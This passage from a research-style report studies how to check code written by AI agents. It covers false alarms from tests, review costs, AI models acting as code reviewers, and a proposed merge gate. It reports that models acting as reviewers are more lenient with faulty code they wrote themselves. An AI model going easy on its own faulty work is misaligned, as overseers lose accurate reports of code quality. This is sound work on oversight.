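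The more informative message also led both models to break a passing test more often, in about 12% of rounds, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5 and 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol after a bare message. Agents change more code when they know what to fix, so somebody has to rerun the other tests afterwards.

### False alarms and cost

A real check will sometimes reject correct work, for example because of a flaky test. Cuadron and Gupta's false-alarm experiment, described earlier, measured the harm from such rejections on 100 chains with two models, again with each chain run in a single conversation.

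| Correct submissions rejected | Chains completed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Chains completed by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 64% |
| 1 in 10 | 58% | 64% |
| 1 in 5 | 54% | 58% |
| 3 in 10 | 46% | 61% |
| 2 in 5 | 49% | 53% |
| 1 in 2 | 47% | 53% |
| No outside check at all | 44% | 49% |

A false alarm rate of one in ten reduced the gain by at most 2 points, while a rate of one in two erased most of it. With 100 chains per cell, each difference is uncertain by several points. The browser suite in the earlier example, where 42% of runs fail at random, would therefore give poor feedback even though each of its tests is nearly always right.

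The 2-point figure applies only to continued conversations. When each extra round opened a new conversation, five models scored between 7 points lower and 4 points higher with a check that gave one false alarm in ten than with a perfect check. Each difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 41% of chains with the slightly noisy check and 49% with no check, so for that model the noisy check may have been worse than none.

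Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running the hidden tests takes 16 to 17 seconds and costs about $0.001 per submission, assuming four processors at five cents an hour each. Checking all 20 requests would therefore cost about two cents, while the model calls for one chain averaged $9 to $22 in their earlier runs. The extra repair rounds cost more than the tests, adding 47 to 294 model calls per chain. The estimate excludes the cost of writing and maintaining the tests, and most of the projects are tiny. The failed and cancelled browser-test runs on Zabriskie cost about a dollar each, roughly a thousand times the estimate for one submission.

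### Models as reviewers

A team without good tests could ask a second model to check the work. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models judge 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, without knowing who had written them. The reviewers could explore the code and run their own tests. Seven models, including all the Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but still accepted 40% to 55% of it, and they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

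Youden's J puts both kinds of error into one number:

J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1

A reviewer's J is the share of wrong code it rejects plus the share of correct code it accepts, minus 1. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin scores 0. Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting 23.0% of wrong code and accepting 92.2% of correct code, for a J of 0.152. GPT-6 Astra rejected far more of the wrong code, but it rejected correct code almost as often, so its J was 0.01.

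Even Opus 5.5 would screen submissions poorly, because most of them are correct. Suppose 86 of 1,000 submissions contain a new fault, about the rate in the chains. Opus 5.5 would reject about 20 of those 86 and about 71 of the 914 without one, so nearly four in five of its rejections would be mistaken. The share of faulty code among accepted submissions would fall only from 8.6% to 7.3%.

Models also accepted wrong implementations more often when they had written them. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models', while Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of other models'. If a model must review the code, it should probably not be the one that wrote it.

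Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) got much better results from the same model in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Their AI reviewers judged 90 agent-written patches for the web framework Django, and could see the full repository and run tests. All the patches had passed the ordinary SWE-bench tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At high effort, Opus 5.5 rejected 55% of the wrong patches and 6% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.49, at 12 cents per review. The much smaller Haiku 5.5 reached a J of 0.38 for less than a cent per review.

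These reviewers had little information that Cuadron and Gupta's lacked, so extra information doesn't obviously explain the difference. The tasks, review instructions and labels all differed. The labels are especially weak. A model checked the 55 patches labelled "wrong" and judged that the bug report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 and didn't require it for 32, so some of the wrong acceptances may have been reasonable. Opus 5.5 could also recall many of the official Django fixes from training. This didn't obviously help, since reviews that used recalled fixes accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% for the rest. Shen and Zhang's company makes a product that puts every change through this kind of review, although their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate doesn't favour the product.

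Test results help reviewers far more. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six older or smaller models review patches by GPT-5.4. Given an organised summary of the change but no test results, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the faulty patches and 62% of the good ones. With the official test results added, five of the six models rejected more faulty patches and fewer good ones, and GPT-4.1 and one other model judged all 122 patches correctly.

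Those results also decided which patches counted as correct, so the reviewers only had to read the answer from them. Some still got it wrong, including Qwen-2.5-72B, which rejected 47% of the correct patches. Guo and colleagues examined false rejections in a related set of patches and found that the reviewer had written that the tests failed when the evidence showed that they had passed. A short program can compare test results without making that mistake.

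Guo and colleagues then replaced the official tests with checks a real project could have, using automatic code checks and new tests written by a model. They kept a new test only if it failed on the unpatched code. The system rejected 76% of the faulty patches but also 66% of the good ones. When a new test still failed on the patched code, rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time. When it passed, accepting the patch was right only 30% of the time. Both figures are close to what guessing would give, because 74% of all the patches were faulty, although that share may have been different among the patches these tests decided.

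| Review setup | Wrong code rejected | Correct code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta, GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 58% | 0.01 |
| Guo and colleagues, automatic checks, new tests and a small model | 76% | 66% | 0.10 |
| Cuadron and Gupta, Opus 5.5 | 23% | 8% | 0.15 |
| Shen and colleagues, Haiku 5.5 at high effort | 49% | 11% | 0.38 |
| Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 at high effort | 55% | 6% | 0.49 |
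| Guo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with official test results | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) reports 80% to 87% accuracy from a single model call when the reviewer could see both the correct patch and the tests of the new behaviour. In everyday work, reviewers don't have the correct patch. Just telling a reviewer that all tests passed doesn't seem to help much. In a study cited by *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), it made no significant difference to the verdicts of two model judges.

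### A merge check built from these parts

The measured interventions fit together into a check that a team could run on every change.

1. Before the agent starts, run the full test suite on the current code several times and save the result of each test. Mark any test whose result varies as flaky.
2. After the change, run the tests that depend on the edited code. If one that passed before now fails, return it to the agent at once.
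3. When those tests pass, run the full suite on the exact commit, on a server the agent can't alter.
4. Block the merge if any test that passed in the baseline run now fails, no longer runs or has disappeared. A person can approve an exception when the request called for the new behaviour.
5. Give the agent the name and output of each failing test, preferably in the same conversation, and repeat from step 2. After about three failed rounds, pass the problem to a person.
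6. Once somebody has checked the tests of the new behaviour, merge them along with the change, so that they protect it from the next one.

In the gift-card example, this check would stop Monday's change because the refund test went from pass to fail. Tuesday's agent would then start from code in which refunds work, with no old failure to dismiss.

The block in step 4 has to actually keep the change from going ahead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the change.

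| Part of the check | Measured support |
|---|---|
| Baseline run | No direct trial. The false-alarm experiment shows what it costs to blame an agent for failures it didn't cause. |
| Affected tests first | Moderate for saving time, from PerfAgent. Weak for preventing regressions, from TDAD. |
| Full suite | No direct trial. It catches breaks that the selection misses. |
| Blocking the merge | No direct trial. It follows from the definition of a regression. |
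| Returning failures to the agent | Good. Completion rose for all ten models, clearly for seven. |
| Naming the failing test | Good. It raised repairs by 16 to 28 points for the four models with results. |
| Retesting after each repair | Indirect. Repair rounds broke other tests. |
| Keeping the tests of earlier requests | Some. Showing them to the agent raised success by 4 to 5 points for two models. |

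Nobody has tested the whole check, and the gains from its parts may not be additive. Running the affected tests first only saves time, since the full suite runs anyway. The advice to stop after three rounds is based on results from GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, for which each round after the fourth repaired at most another 3% of misses.

A model reviewer is not on the list because one as unreliable as those in the larger study would block too much good work. It could still be useful as an adviser. At 12 cents or less per review, Opus 5.5 caught about half of the Django patches that had passed the ordinary tests but failed stricter ones. Someone can turn a sound objection into a test that also checks later changes.

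The check can't catch anything the suite doesn't cover. Most regressions on BOBA-Bench broke the agent's own earlier work, which only the hidden tests covered, so a team that skips step 6 would have little protection against them. The check also wouldn't catch most silent misses unless someone other than the agent wrote a test for the new request.
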